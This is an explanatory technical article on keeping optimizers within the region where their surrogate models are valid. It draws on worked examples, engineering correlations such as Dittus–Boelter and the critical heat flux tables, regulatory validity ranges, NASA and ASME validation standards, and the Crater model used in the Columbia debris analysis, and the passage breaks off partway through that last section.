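# Support constraints and trust regions: keeping optimizers inside a model's validated domain

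## Why optimizers leave the region where their model is accurate

An optimizer is any procedure that looks for the input with the highest value of some function. It usually works on a model of what people care about, because measuring the real thing at every point would be impractical. The model is accurate for some inputs and badly wrong for others. Support constraints and trust regions restrict the search. A support constraint keeps it among inputs that resemble the data used to build the model. A trust region keeps it near the current solution, and moves and changes size as the search goes on. Engineers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have built versions of both, often under different names.

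We write f for the true objective, g for the surrogate (the faster model that the optimizer uses in place of f), and D for the permitted region, the set of inputs the optimizer may return. Car engine design is a typical use of surrogates. A physics simulation of even a short drive can take hours, so Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, optimize a neural network instead. The surrogate's errors do the most harm when nobody can take new measurements during the search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) review methods for that situation in *Offline Model-Based Optimization* and warn that optimizers find inputs far from the data where the model's errors look like excellent results.

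### A farmer, a straight line and a bad dose

Suppose a farmer wants to find the most profitable fertilizer dose x between 0 and 5, and the true profit is f(x) = x − x²/4. Profit peaks at 1 when x = 2 and becomes negative past x = 4. The farmer doesn't know this formula and has only tried doses from 0 to 1. The surrogate is the straight line through the results at x = 0 and x = 1, g(x) = 0.75x.

The line is a good model on [0,1]. The gap f(x) − g(x) equals x(1 − x)/4, which never exceeds 0.0625 there, and ordinary scatter in the trial results could easily hide it. Past x = 1 the line overestimates f by a growing amount, 0.5 at x = 2 and 5 at x = 5. A search for the highest g over the whole range returns x = 5, where the prediction is 3.75 and the true value is −1.25.

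Although no part of this search looks for errors, it can still favor them. Since g is the sum of f and the model's error, an input can score well on g because f is high there or because the model overestimates f. Fitting has kept the error small near the data, but nothing has kept it small farther away, and a wide search covers many inputs far from the data. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, add a geometric reason: the solutions of optimization problems often sit at the extremes of the allowed range, and a model's accuracy generally deteriorates away from its data. The line's maximum, for example, has to be at an endpoint. Yang and colleagues had the same problem when an early version of their search returned an engine with negative emissions.

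*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes this as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In the "extremal" form, a proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but optimization pushes beyond that range to where the relation no longer holds. According to the essay, this form is hard to anticipate because behavior changes sharply and often without warning. The farmer's trials are an example, since no result below x = 1 indicates a loss at x = 5.

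### What "inside the domain" means

The obvious fix is to search only within a permitted region D. People describe this region with several terms that are easy to confuse.

A *validity domain* is the set of inputs on which someone claims that the model's error stays within a stated bound. A *validation domain* is the set of conditions at which someone has compared the model with experiment, and it is usually smaller than the set where people use the model. (Engineers left the Crater model's validation domain without an optimizer when they applied the model to the debris strike on the space shuttle Columbia.) The *support* of a dataset is the set of inputs to which the process that generated the data gives positive probability, or in practice a probability above some threshold. For the farmer, the support is [0,1]. If the farmer has compared the line with trials across that interval, the validation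 domain is also [0,1]. The validity domain depends on how much error the farmer will tolerate. With a tolerance of 0.5, the line is valid up to x = 2, though no trial has shown it.

*Interpolation* means prediction between data points, and *extrapolation* means prediction beyond them. The difference is obvious when there is only one input. For several inputs, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues explain in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) that the common convention is to count a point as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex set that contains every data point. They regard staying in the hull as necessary for validity but not sufficient, because a hull can include regions with no data. If the farmer had tried only doses near 0 and near 1, a dose of 0.5 would still count as interpolation.

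The literature uses the term "validity domain" loosely. Schweidtmann and colleagues reserve it for regions with dense enough training data. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, use it for the extra constraint that keeps an optimizer near the data, and mention that others call this constraint a trust region.

### What the restriction costs and what it buys

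The performance of a restricted search depends on two quantities. The first, the *restriction loss*, is the true value of the best solution anywhere minus the true value of the best solution inside D. The second, ε, is the largest model error inside D.

Let x* be the true optimum, b the truly best point inside D, and s the point in D that the search returns because g is highest there. The loss against the true optimum splits in two:

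f(x*) − f(s) = [f(x*) − f(b)] + [f(b) − f(s)]

The first bracket is the price of restriction. The second splits again:

f(b) − f(s) = [f(b) − g(b)] + [g(b) − g(s)] + [g(s) − f(s)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because s maximizes g on D. Each of the other two is at most ε. So

**loss ≤ price of restriction + 2ε**

Alizadeh, Bhargava and colleagues (2023), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove a slightly sharper and more general form of the second part, which replaces 2ε with the sum of the errors at the best point and the chosen point. Large errors at other points do no harm, but nobody knows beforehand which points those are.

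For the farmer, every term can be worked out:

| Permitted region D | Search returns | Predicted g | True f | Price of restriction | Largest error ε | Bound on loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,1] | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| [0,2] | 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| [0,3] | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| [0,5] | 5 | 3.75 | −1.25 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2.25 |

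Widening D never increases the loss caused by restriction and never decreases ε, because the larger region contains every point of the smaller one. A small widening sometimes leaves ε unchanged. For example, extending D from [0,1] to [0,1.2] keeps ε at 0.0625 and lowers the loss caused by restriction from 0.25 to 0.16. The bound is lowest when D ends at about 1.21, but the actual loss keeps falling until D ends at 2. The bound therefore limits the worst-case loss but predicts the actual loss poorly.

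In the row for [0,2], the chosen dose is optimal, but the farmer earns 0.5 less profit than predicted. Zhu and Burer have separate measures for the prediction and the choice. *Function value error* is the gap between prediction and truth at the chosen point, which is 0.5 here, and *optimal solution error* is the distance from the chosen point to the true optimum, which is zero.

The farmer could not fill in this table. More trials between 0 and 1 would give a decent estimate of ε on [0,1], but the loss from restriction and ε on any wider region depend on f at doses nobody has tried. In practice, people can often estimate how accurate the model is inside the data, but they have to guess how much they lose by staying there.

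It also matters that ε is the *largest* error. Standard tests report a model's average error over data like the training data, and a low average error is a much weaker guarantee. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a result by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm can learn these functions to high average accuracy from a modest number of samples, and it can find the minimum efficiently if it can query them freely. But with only a polynomial number of samples, no algorithm can guarantee a point whose value is much closer than 1/2 (half the full range) to the minimum value. The location of the minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the input dimensions, and the samples almost never reveal the part of the grouping needed to find the minimum.

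An optimizer may not need accuracy everywhere in D, though. Qian and colleagues prove that for certain problems and algorithms, such as projected gradient descent on convex functions, accuracy along the optimizer's path is enough. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) uses a similar idea in engineering. Its method optimizes a shape together with the maneuvers it has to perform, and requires the surrogate to be valid only at the conditions that the current best maneuvers pass through. Requiring validity at every possible condition would reject good designs because of conditions that no maneuver reaches.

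### Setting the region and enforcing it

Sometimes an authority sets D in advance, as when a design code gives the range of dimensions for which an equation holds. Sometimes an algorithm draws D around the data, using a box, a hull or a more flexible boundary. In both cases D usually stays fixed during the search. Other methods move D as they go. The optimizer takes a step inside a small region, measures the true f at the new point, then enlarges the region if the surrogate predicted well and shrinks it if not. This requires new measurements of f, so it doesn't work when the dataset is fixed.

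How to enforce D is a separate choice. A hard limit forbids every point outside D, while a penalty allows such points but lowers their score, usually by more the farther out they are. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos, 2022) describes both for trained models, with hulls and classifiers as constraints and distance to the training data as a penalty.

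Using a penalty means choosing its size instead of where to put a boundary. Suppose the farmer subtracts k(x − 1)² from the prediction for any dose above 1. With k = 0.375, the search returns x = 2, the true optimum. With k = 1, it returns 1.375, for a true profit of about 0.90. With k = 0.1, it returns 4.75, and the farmer loses about 0.89. The trials on [0,1] don't help the farmer choose k.

If the farmer has a number c(x) for each dose x that is guaranteed to be at least as large as the model's error there, one principled choice is to maximize g(x) − c(x), which is a lower bound on the true profit. Alizadeh and colleagues show that the resulting dose earns at most 2c(x*) less than the best dose, x*. This guarantee doesn't depend on how much the model overestimates profit at other doses. But if x* is far from the data, a valid c(x*) is large and the guarantee is weak.

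### When the choice is a policy

So far the optimizer has returned a single input. In reinforcement learning and much of data-driven decision-making, it returns a *policy*, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The permitted region is then often a set of policies close to an old one, so defining it requires a measure of how far apart two policies are.

For example, in a state with two actions, A and B, the old policy that generated the data might pick A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A new policy might pick each with probability 0.5.

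*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same event. For a finite set of actions, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the policies' action probabilities, here ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from p to q is the sum over actions of p × log(p/q). With natural logarithms, KL(new‖old) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, while KL(old‖new) ≈ 0.37. Because the two directions give different values, a limit on KL divergence has to specify which one it uses. If the old policy had never picked B, so that B was outside its support, KL(new‖old) would be infinite, while KL(old‖new) would be only 0.69.

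These distances matter because they limit how much the surrogate's average error can rise when the policy changes. Suppose the model's error is 0.01 on A, which the data cover well, and 1 on B. The average error is then 0.109 under the old policy and 0.505 under the new one. In general, the average error can rise by at most the total variation distance times the difference between the largest and smallest error. Here that limit is 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396, which equals the actual rise. Capping KL divergence also limits the rise, because KL divergence is at least twice the square of total variation distance (Pinsker's inequality). Keeping KL below 0.02 therefore keeps total variation below 0.1.

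A policy can stay inside the support of the data without staying close to the old policy. For example, a policy that always picks B uses only actions that appear in the data, but its total variation distance from the old policy is 0.9.

### Errors inside the region

Restricting the search to D protects against the model's errors outside D, but not against errors inside it, which account for the 2ε in the bound. Suppose one botched trial causes the farmer's surrogate to predict a profit of 2 at x = 0.2, where the true profit is 0.19. A search restricted to [0,1] will still choose x = 0.2.

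An optimizer can overestimate the option it picks even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two options are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 three times in four, so its expected value is 0.5. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) discusses this bias as the "optimizer's curse", a term from Smith and Winkler's 2006 work. Restricting the optimizer to the region covered by the data does not remove the bias, because both options are in the data.

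Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the effect can get with models that pass the usual checks. They simulated matching refugees to cities, closely following a published study, but built the simulation so that no assignment could beat random placement. The standard method, which scores the optimized assignment with a predictive model, reported employment gains of around 60%. In a separate theoretical example, the false gain could be arbitrarily large even though the model was accurate and stable on held-out data, the historical decisions were random, and the policy was chosen and scored on different samples. Because the historical decisions were random, every option had support, so a support constraint would have excluded nothing. The false gain came from a bias introduced by the model's fitting procedure,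 which was small on average over the historical decisions but much larger over the decisions the optimizer selected.

The published gains from refugee matching may still be real. Bansak and colleagues, whose method the simulation copied, responded with new estimates that don't rely on a predictive model. The standard technique for making such estimates uses recorded outcomes only from cases where the historical decision agrees with the proposed one. It therefore needs past data that contain the proposed decisions, and when there are many possible decisions, such cases become rare and the estimates very noisy.

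## Validity ranges written into engineering correlations and design codes

Engineers worked with permitted regions long before anyone optimized a neural network. They rely heavily on *empirical correlations*, formulas that researchers fit to measurements because the underlying physics is too complicated to calculate directly. A correlation usually comes with a range, such as flow speeds between 1 and 5 meters per second. The conditions tested in the experiments are the formula's validation domain, and the published range is a claim about its validity domain. The range is supposed to reflect the experiments, but it often doesn't, and people who publish correlations sometimes claim a much wider range than anyone has tested.

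### A formula for heat transfer in pipes

The Dittus–Boelter correlation predicts how well heat passes between a pipe wall and the turbulent fluid inside:

**Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8 Pr^n**

Here n is 0.4 when the wall heats the fluid and 0.3 when it cools it. The other symbols are dimensionless groups, combinations of quantities whose units cancel.

- The Nusselt number, Nu = hD/k, measures heat transfer. D is the pipe's inner diameter, k is the fluid's thermal conductivity, and h is the heat flow per unit of wall area per degree of temperature difference.
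- The Reynolds number, Re = ρVD/μ, depends on the fluid's density ρ, speed V and viscosity μ. Flow is smooth (laminar) at low values and turbulent at high ones.
- The Prandtl number, Pr = μc/k, where c is specific heat, is a property of the fluid. It is about 0.7 for air, between 2 and 10 for water in most pipes, and often in the hundreds for oils.

Stating the range in these dimensionless groups lets each experiment cover more cases. Two long, smooth pipes with the same Re and Pr should have the same Nu, so a test on a narrow pipe also covers a pipe twice as wide with the same fluid at half the speed. A limit on speed alone would be too strict for wide pipes and too loose for narrow ones. One drawback is that the same quantities appear on both sides of the equation, as Electronics Cooling's *There must be an ideal world* points out for a similar formula. This overlap can account for part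 of an apparently good fit.

Sources give different validity ranges for the Dittus–Boelter correlation. Meyer, Everts and colleagues (2019), in *Heat transfer coefficients of laminar, transitional, quasi-turbulent and turbulent flow*, list Re from 3,000 to 1,000,000 and Pr from 0.7 to 120. The software reference page *Internal Forced Convection* lists Re from 10,000 to 120,000 and Pr from 0.6 to 160. The correlation's name is also doubtful, since Williams, in *If the Dittus and Boelter equation is really the McAdams equation*, found conclusive evidence that the modern version came from McAdams.

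Pipe length also matters because heat transfer is better near the inlet, before the flow has settled. An earlier general form of the equation included a term for D/L, the ratio of diameter to length. Meyer and colleagues explain that Dittus and Boelter dropped this term because the pipes in their data were so long that it hardly mattered. Textbooks usually account for length by limiting the equation to pipes at least about ten diameters long.

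Textbooks also warn of errors as large as 25% within the range. A newer correlation by Gnielinski makes a useful comparison:

**Nu = (f/8)(Re − 1000)Pr / [1 + 12.7√(f/8)(Pr^(2/3) − 1)]**, with f = (0.79 ln Re − 1.64)^−2

This version leaves out corrections for short pipes and large temperature differences. With those corrections, the formula predicted nearly 90% of about 800 measurements to within 20%. The table shows both formulas applied to water with Pr = 5 being heated in a long pipe. The last row uses the standard theoretical result for laminar flow under uniform heating because neither formula applies there.

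| Re | Dittus–Boelter Nu | Comparison Nu | Dittus–Boelter is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 251 | 285 (Gnielinski) | 12% lower |
| 4,000 | 33 | 28 (Gnielinski) | 18% higher |
| 2,000 | 19 | 4.4 (laminar theory) | more than 4 times as high |

At Re = 50,000 the Dittus–Boelter and Gnielinski formulas agree about as well as one could expect. At 4,000 Dittus–Boelter is inside one of its published ranges and outside the other, and its estimate is now higher than Gnielinski's instead of lower. At 2,000 it is badly wrong because the turbulent mixing that carried the heat has stopped. Its predicted Nusselt number of 19 wouldn't look suspicious, but an engineer who used it to choose a cooling pipe would expect more than four times the real heat transfer.

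### Ranges wider than the experiments

Meyer and colleagues reviewed the experiments they could obtain behind the best-known correlations. The highest Reynolds number in those tests was 401,600, and the highest Prandtl number in a turbulent test was, to their knowledge, 276, with light motor oil. Yet one published range extends to a Reynolds number of 5 million, and Gnielinski's extends to a Prandtl number of 100,000. Viscous fluids are hard to pump fast, so many of the tests at the highest Prandtl numbers weren't turbulent.

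Extrapolating like this can still work. The same researchers fitted a new correlation to 1,180 of their own measurements, with Prandtl numbers from 3 to 10. Its average deviation was under 5% on those data and 14% on older data with Prandtl numbers from 0.47 to 276. Some of the increase may come from scatter in the older measurements, most of which have no uncertainty estimates.

### The critical heat flux table

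Boiling water cools a surface well until the heat flow per unit area reaches a limit, the *critical heat flux*. Above this limit, cooling drops sharply and the surface heats up, which can damage the fuel in a reactor. Researchers have published more than 500 correlations for the limit in water-cooled tubes alone. Groeneveld and colleagues developed a lookup table as a more general alternative. Groeneveld's report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Critical Heat Flux Data Used to Generate the 2006 Groeneveld Lookup Tables* (2019), documents the 2006 version.

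The critical heat flux table has three inputs: pressure from 0.1 to 20 megapascals, mass flux from 0 to 7,500 kilograms per square meter per second, and quality from −50% to 100%. Quality is roughly the share of the flow's mass that is steam, and negative values mean water below its boiling point. Users interpolate between entries. In an example from F-Chart Software, water at 1.5 megapascals and 32% quality flows through a 9-millimeter tube at 0.1 kilograms per second, a mass flux of about 1,570. The resulting critical heat flux is 3.6 megawatts per square meter.

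The table is based on more than 25,000 measurements from 62 data sets. They come from tubes 3 to 25 millimeters in diameter with water flowing upward, and Groeneveld converted them all to a standard diameter of 8 millimeters. Reactor fuel usually consists of bundles of rods, so engineers have to correct for geometry. Fuel vendors keep some of the relevant data secret.

Measurements cover only part of the table. Data are scarce at high flow with high quality, at low flow with low quality, and at pressures between 0.2 and 0.5 megapascals. Groeneveld and colleagues filled the gaps with values from other prediction methods, then smoothed the result. A condensed version of the table is shaded to show how much to trust each entry. Unshaded entries come directly from experiments, and light gray ones come from calculations whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Medium gray entries are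 for conditions that were often impossible to test, and they are included only to help interpolation nearby. The shading is more informative than the table's outer limits, but a program that reads only the numbers can't use it.

### Conditions attached by a regulator

A regulator can make a correlation's range a binding condition. For pressurized-water reactors, it also requires a margin for error inside the range. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a 2019 draft by Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues on the NRC staff, describes how to calculate this margin from the ratio of measured to predicted critical heat flux in each validation test. If these ratios follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the analyst calculates m − ks, where k depends on the number of tests. At least 95% of future ratios should exceed this value, with 95%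 confidence. Its reciprocal, usually rounded up, becomes the minimum allowed ratio of predicted critical heat flux to actual heat flux.

Suppose 300 tests have m = 1 and s = 0.08. Then k is about 1.8, m − ks is 0.856, and the minimum ratio is 1.17. This guarantee is weaker than a cap on the largest error ε because it allows some cases beyond the limit. It also assumes that the tests represent the conditions in which people will use the model.

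The NRC approved two such correlations from NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, with minimum ratios of 1.17 and 1.21. The approval covers license applications involving NuScale's own reactor design, "under the conditions and limitations" in the NRC's safety evaluation. Another company couldn't simply adopt either formula for a different reactor, even if its pressures and flows fell in the same range. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for NuScale Statistical Subchannel Analysis Methodology LTR* (2024) places the same restriction on an entire method of analysis. For computer codes, the NRC describes a broader check, which compares all of a code's models with applicable experiments or exact solutions and confirms that the combined uncertainty is smaller than the design margin.

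Someone also has to make sure the model stays within its validity range during a calculation. Kaizer and colleagues rank the ways to do this. The lowest-ranked is for an analyst to check the output for violations afterward. A program can instead print a warning, but users may not realize how serious it is. NRC staff have mostly accepted programs that report an error, and some of these also stop the simulation immediately.

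### Limits in structural codes

Structural design codes also contain formulas fitted to tests. In ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's building code, the formulas for the shear force a beam's concrete can carry use the square root of the concrete's compressive strength. The code caps that square root at 100 psi, the value for 10,000-psi concrete (about 69 megapascals). A designer can use stronger concrete but normally gets no credit for the extra strength in the shear calculation. According to the commentary, the cap exists because test data and practical experience with stronger concretes are lacking. The cap doesn't apply to beams with enough steel reinforcement against shear.

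Unlike the hard limits and penalties described earlier, this restriction keeps the prediction at its boundary value when the design leaves the tested range. The farmer could do the same by assuming that profit stays at 0.75 for every dose above 1. That would remove the incentive to choose a huge dose, but it would still overestimate profit at x = 5, where the farmer loses money. A capped prediction is only safe if the true value doesn't fall below it. This is a concern with very strong concrete, because its cracks tend to run through the stones instead of around them, leaving smoother surfaces that slide more easily.

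The 2004 edition of Eurocode 2, the European concrete code, has a recommended maximum strength class of C90/105, meaning 90 megapascals in cylinder tests and 105 in cube tests. The British annex has a stricter rule for shear above class C50/60, which calls for tests or a satisfactory record with the particular mix, including its aggregate. Otherwise, designers can use the shear strength of C50/60.

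The 2005 Eurocode rules for wind cover buildings up to 200 meters tall, and their formula for average wind speed is also valid only up to 200 meters. The formula assumes that speed rises with the logarithm of height, which describes strong winds well near the ground but less reliably higher up.

### How designers get past a limit

People do build towers above 200 meters. Beyond a code's limit, designers lose the standard calculation and have to supply other evidence.

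For wind loads, the usual evidence is a wind tunnel test on a scale model, often with models of the surrounding buildings. The tunnel has to reproduce how wind speed and turbulence change with height. Under the American standard ASCE 7, a favorable test generally can't reduce the main structure's overall wind loads below 80% of the standard calculation. One reason for this limit is that a neighboring building that shelters the tower today could be gone in ten years.

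Designers can also test prototypes of a component. The Eurocodes' method calculates a characteristic strength by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average measured strength. The multiple shrinks as the number of tests grows, so more testing allows a less conservative value. If nobody knows the variability beforehand, the multiple is 3.37 for three tests and 1.92 for ten. For a component with an average strength of 100 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 10, three tests would justify a characteristic strength of about 66 kilonewtons and ten would justify about 81.

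In *performance-based design*, engineers show directly that a structure will behave acceptably instead of following a code's detailed rules. Engineers in the western United States have used it for concrete towers that exceed the height limits in the earthquake rules. They simulate the building's response to a set of strong ground motions, and independent experts review the work. This evidence depends on the accuracy of the simulation, so engineers still need tests of walls, joints and other parts to support it.

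Many codes provide a general way to approve designs that their rules don't cover. Under the International Building Code, the local official can approve an alternative that is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in qualities such as strength, fire resistance and safety. ACI 318 has a similar provision, which lets a system's sponsor present its data to the building official or a board of examiners. The applicant has to make the case, and the outcome depends partly on the competence of whoever judges it.

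In the nuclear industry, a company can ask the regulator to widen a correlation's validity range. NuScale Power's *Applicability Range Extension of NSP4 Critical Heat Flux Correlation* (2022) proposed a wider range for one of the company's two critical heat flux correlations and included results from two series of tests. The NRC issued its final safety evaluation in April 2023, and NuScale submitted the approved version later that month.

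Engineers can also justify extrapolation with another model. In *Quantification of Uncertainties Associated With Using 28-Element BLA CHF Correlation*, Hasanein, Parlatan and colleagues relied on a more detailed computer code, which represents the physics of the flow, to support using a fuel-bundle correlation outside the conditions of its tests. This is weaker evidence than new measurements, because the second model needs its own support in the region where it is used to justify the first.

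### Combinations nobody has tested

Most of these ranges limit one variable at a time. Together the limits form a box, and a point can be inside the box but far from any experiment. For example, a fluid with Pr = 100 flowing at Re = 200,000 is within the ranges that Meyer and colleagues list for Dittus–Boelter and Gnielinski, and experimenters have reached each value separately in turbulent flow. But in the source experiments that Meyer and colleagues could readily obtain, every test above Re = 200,000 used a fluid with a Prandtl number below 19. When the fluid is being heated, Dittus–Boelter predicts a Nusselt number of about 2,530 and Gnielinski about 3,100, and we can't determine from those experiments which is closer.

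A validity range that limits each variable separately can include physically impossible combinations. The critical heat flux table covers pressures down to 0.1 megapascals and qualities down to −50%, but Groeneveld notes in his NRC report that at low pressure, a quality below about −20% would require water colder than 0°C.

Kaizer and colleagues give an example of a gap in test data that is easy to miss. Suppose a laboratory runs its low-pressure tests at low flow and its high-pressure tests at high flow. Checking each variable separately shows data across its entire range, but no tests cover low pressure with high flow. Plotting the variables in pairs would expose this gap. NRC staff commonly accept such plots, and a model with six inputs needs 15 of them. Pairwise plots can still hide a gap that involves three or more variables.

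NRC staff distinguish the *application domain*, the box in which the software allows the model to run, from the *expected domain*, the smaller and more irregular region where the reactor is likely to operate. The expected domain needs good data coverage, but parts of the box without data are acceptable if the reactor won't operate there. Staff may also accept the model in a region without data if its predictions there are sure to err on the safe side. For example, developers often build critical heat flux models to predict zero when the flow stops, although the real value is well above zero.

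This works for a reactor because engineers have a good idea of where it will operate. But an optimizer that can choose any point in the box may well end up in an untested corner.

Checks on the data can miss regions inside a model's validity range where the model is unsafe. Kaizer (2015) planted a region in a critical heat flux model where it overestimated the safe heat flux, and the standard checks failed to find it. He proposed a method that examines up to three variables together, and it found the region. When NRC staff began using this method in real reviews, they found multiple regions that needed more analysis or testing.

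## How a simulation's validation domain is drawn, and the Columbia debris analysis

Engineers fit correlations like Dittus–Boelter directly to measurements, so the range of the tests is a natural starting point for the formula's valid range. Many simulations instead solve equations from basic physics and will produce results for conditions far from any experiment. Engineers therefore have to establish a validation domain by comparing some of the results with measurements. This domain often differs from the *application domain*, the conditions where they intend to use the simulation.

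### Verification and validation

*Verification* checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, while *validation* checks whether those equations describe reality well enough for the intended use. A simulation of a falling feather that ignores air resistance could pass verification but fail validation, because a real feather falls much more slowly than the simulation predicts.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) divides verification into two parts. Code verification checks that the software contains everything in its design and nothing more. Solution verification estimates numerical errors, such as those from steps in time or space that are too large. An analyst might keep halving the step until the answer stops changing, but NASA (2026) warns in the standard's handbook that a stable answer can still be inaccurate.

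The handbook recommends finishing verification before comparing the model with experiments. Otherwise, engineers may blame the model's physics for a mismatch that a programming error caused. A programming error can also cancel out an error in the physics at the tested conditions, so the model looks valid there but fails elsewhere.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for validation in several fields. V&V 20, its 2009 standard for fluid dynamics and heat transfer, starts with the difference between the simulated value S and the measured value D:

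**E = S − D**

This difference includes numerical error, errors in the simulation's inputs and errors in the measurement, as well as any error in the model itself. If the first three are independent and have standard uncertainties u_num, u_input and u_D, their combined uncertainty is

**u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)**

Suppose a simulation predicts a wall temperature of 410 degrees, the measured temperature is 400, and the three uncertainties are 2, 3 and 6 degrees. Then E is 10 and u_val is 7, so the model's own error is probably between 3 and 17 degrees. For about 95% confidence, the analyst doubles the margin, which gives a range from −4 to 24. Because that range includes zero, the test can't show at that confidence level that the model predicts too high a temperature.

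NASA's minimum condition for a favorable comparison is that the uncertainty ranges of the model and the data overlap to some extent. A noisy experiment makes this condition easier to satisfy, so it matters that NASA also has engineers record their acceptance criteria.

Analysts often adjust a model's parameters to match test data, which NASA calls *calibration*. The handbook warns that a change that improves the match for one scenario can worsen it for others. Agreement with the data used for calibration is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the analyst chose the parameters to produce that agreement.

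### From test points to a domain

Each successful comparison gives one validation point. NASA defines the "domain of validation" as the region enclosing all these points. This region includes conditions that no one has tested, and it can have the same kinds of gaps as the ranges of correlations.

A model can have a different validation domain for each of its outputs. For example, an aircraft simulation might predict lift accurately at angles where its drag predictions are poor.

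NASA distinguishes the validation domain from the *domain of verification*, where engineers have shown that the program solves its equations accurately enough, and from the *model limits*, the broadest range in which the software works. Users can extrapolate beyond the validation and verification domains as long as they stay within the model limits, so a run that finishes without an error message is no evidence that the model is valid for those inputs.

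The choice of test scenarios determines the validation domain. NASA tells engineers to consider emergencies, unexpected inputs, human operators, storage and transport, and the transitions between these, as well as normal operation. But people can only plan tests for events they think are possible.

Engineers sometimes validate a model against a more detailed simulation instead of an experiment, and NASA gives surrogates as an example. NASA scores validation evidence from 0 to 4, and a comparison with another simulation earns a 3 or 4 only if that simulation meets the conditions for the same score. A neural network that copied a simulation perfectly would have all the simulation's errors.

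### Full overlap, partial overlap and none

Oberkampf and Roy's textbook *Verification and Validation in Scientific Computing* (2010) distinguishes three ways the validation and application domains can relate.

Full overlap means the entire application domain is inside the validation domain. Suppose engineers have validated an aircraft simulation with wind tunnel tests at 20% to 60% of the speed of sound. If they use it only at 30% to 50%, every prediction is for a speed within the tested range. The predictions can still be wrong, but the tests at lower and higher speeds limit the size of the error, unless the behavior changes sharply in between.

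When the conditions in which a simulation is used only partly overlap its validation domain, some of its predictions fall outside that domain. If the engineers use the same simulation up to 90% of the speed of sound, shock waves will form on the wing at the higher speeds, and the tests don't show how well the simulation predicts their effects.

Sometimes a model's validation domain doesn't overlap at all with the conditions it is used to predict. Engineers can't fly a complete Mars lander through the Martian atmosphere before the mission, so they test parts of it under different conditions on Earth. According to NASA's handbook, the agency depends on models more than most industries do because many of its systems are one of a kind and full tests in operating conditions are limited.

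When a prediction requires extrapolation, Oberkampf and Roy recommend extrapolating the model's error as well. The analyst measures the disagreement between model and experiment at each tested condition, fits a trend to it, and extends the trend to the new condition. They widen the range of predicted outcomes by the upper end of the trend's prediction interval. If the disagreement is about 2%, 3% and 4% at one, two and three times the speed of sound, extending the trend gives about 6% at five times, and the analyst would allow for somewhat more.

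This makes the uncertainty grow with distance from the data, which is more realistic than reusing the average error from the tests. But the error trend is also an extrapolation, and it can fail for the same reason as the model. For Dittus–Boelter, a trend fitted to errors in turbulent flow would not show that the formula is wrong by a factor of four once the flow becomes laminar.

### What the standards require outside the tested conditions

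NASA lets users either stay within the model's permitted uses and its domains of verification and validation, or attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which kind of limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. Reports to decision makers must also warn about violated assumptions and model limits, with at least a rough estimate of the impact.

NASA also scores each proposed use of a model. To get the top score, a use must be inside the validation domain and nearly identical to earlier uses. A use that is only within the model limits can score at most 2 out of 4. The standard sets no minimum score, so each program decides what is acceptable. Programs don't have to follow the standard unless a formal directive requires it, although NASA strongly recommends following it for critical decisions.

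ASME's V&V 20 covers accuracy only at the validation points and leaves accuracy anywhere else, even between tests, to engineering judgment. V&V 40, ASME's 2018 standard for medical devices, has engineers assess how relevant the validation tests are to the intended use. They need stronger evidence when a decision relies heavily on the model or could cause serious harm if wrong.

The US National Academies reached a similar position in *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). They said that validation gives direct information about accuracy only in the domain the observations cover. For predictions elsewhere, they recommended that subject-matter experts assess how relevant the existing tests are.

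These documents all allow extrapolation. A ban would rule out many of the uses for which people most need simulations, including the Mars lander. The documents are instead meant to ensure that someone notices the extrapolation and explains it to the decision maker. This safeguard is weaker than the conditions the NRC attaches to a reactor correlation, and it works only if the analyst can estimate the consequences and the decision maker takes the warning seriously.

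### The debris strike on Columbia

NASA developed its standard partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. A piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003, and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up during its return on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces it to a 1966 equation for impacts by tiny meteoroids, which engineers later adapted to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. They mostly used it on launch day to assess falling ice. Crater predicts the depth p to which debris penetrates a tile:

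**p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))**

L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the projectile. V is the part of its velocity perpendicular to the surface, and V\* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments.

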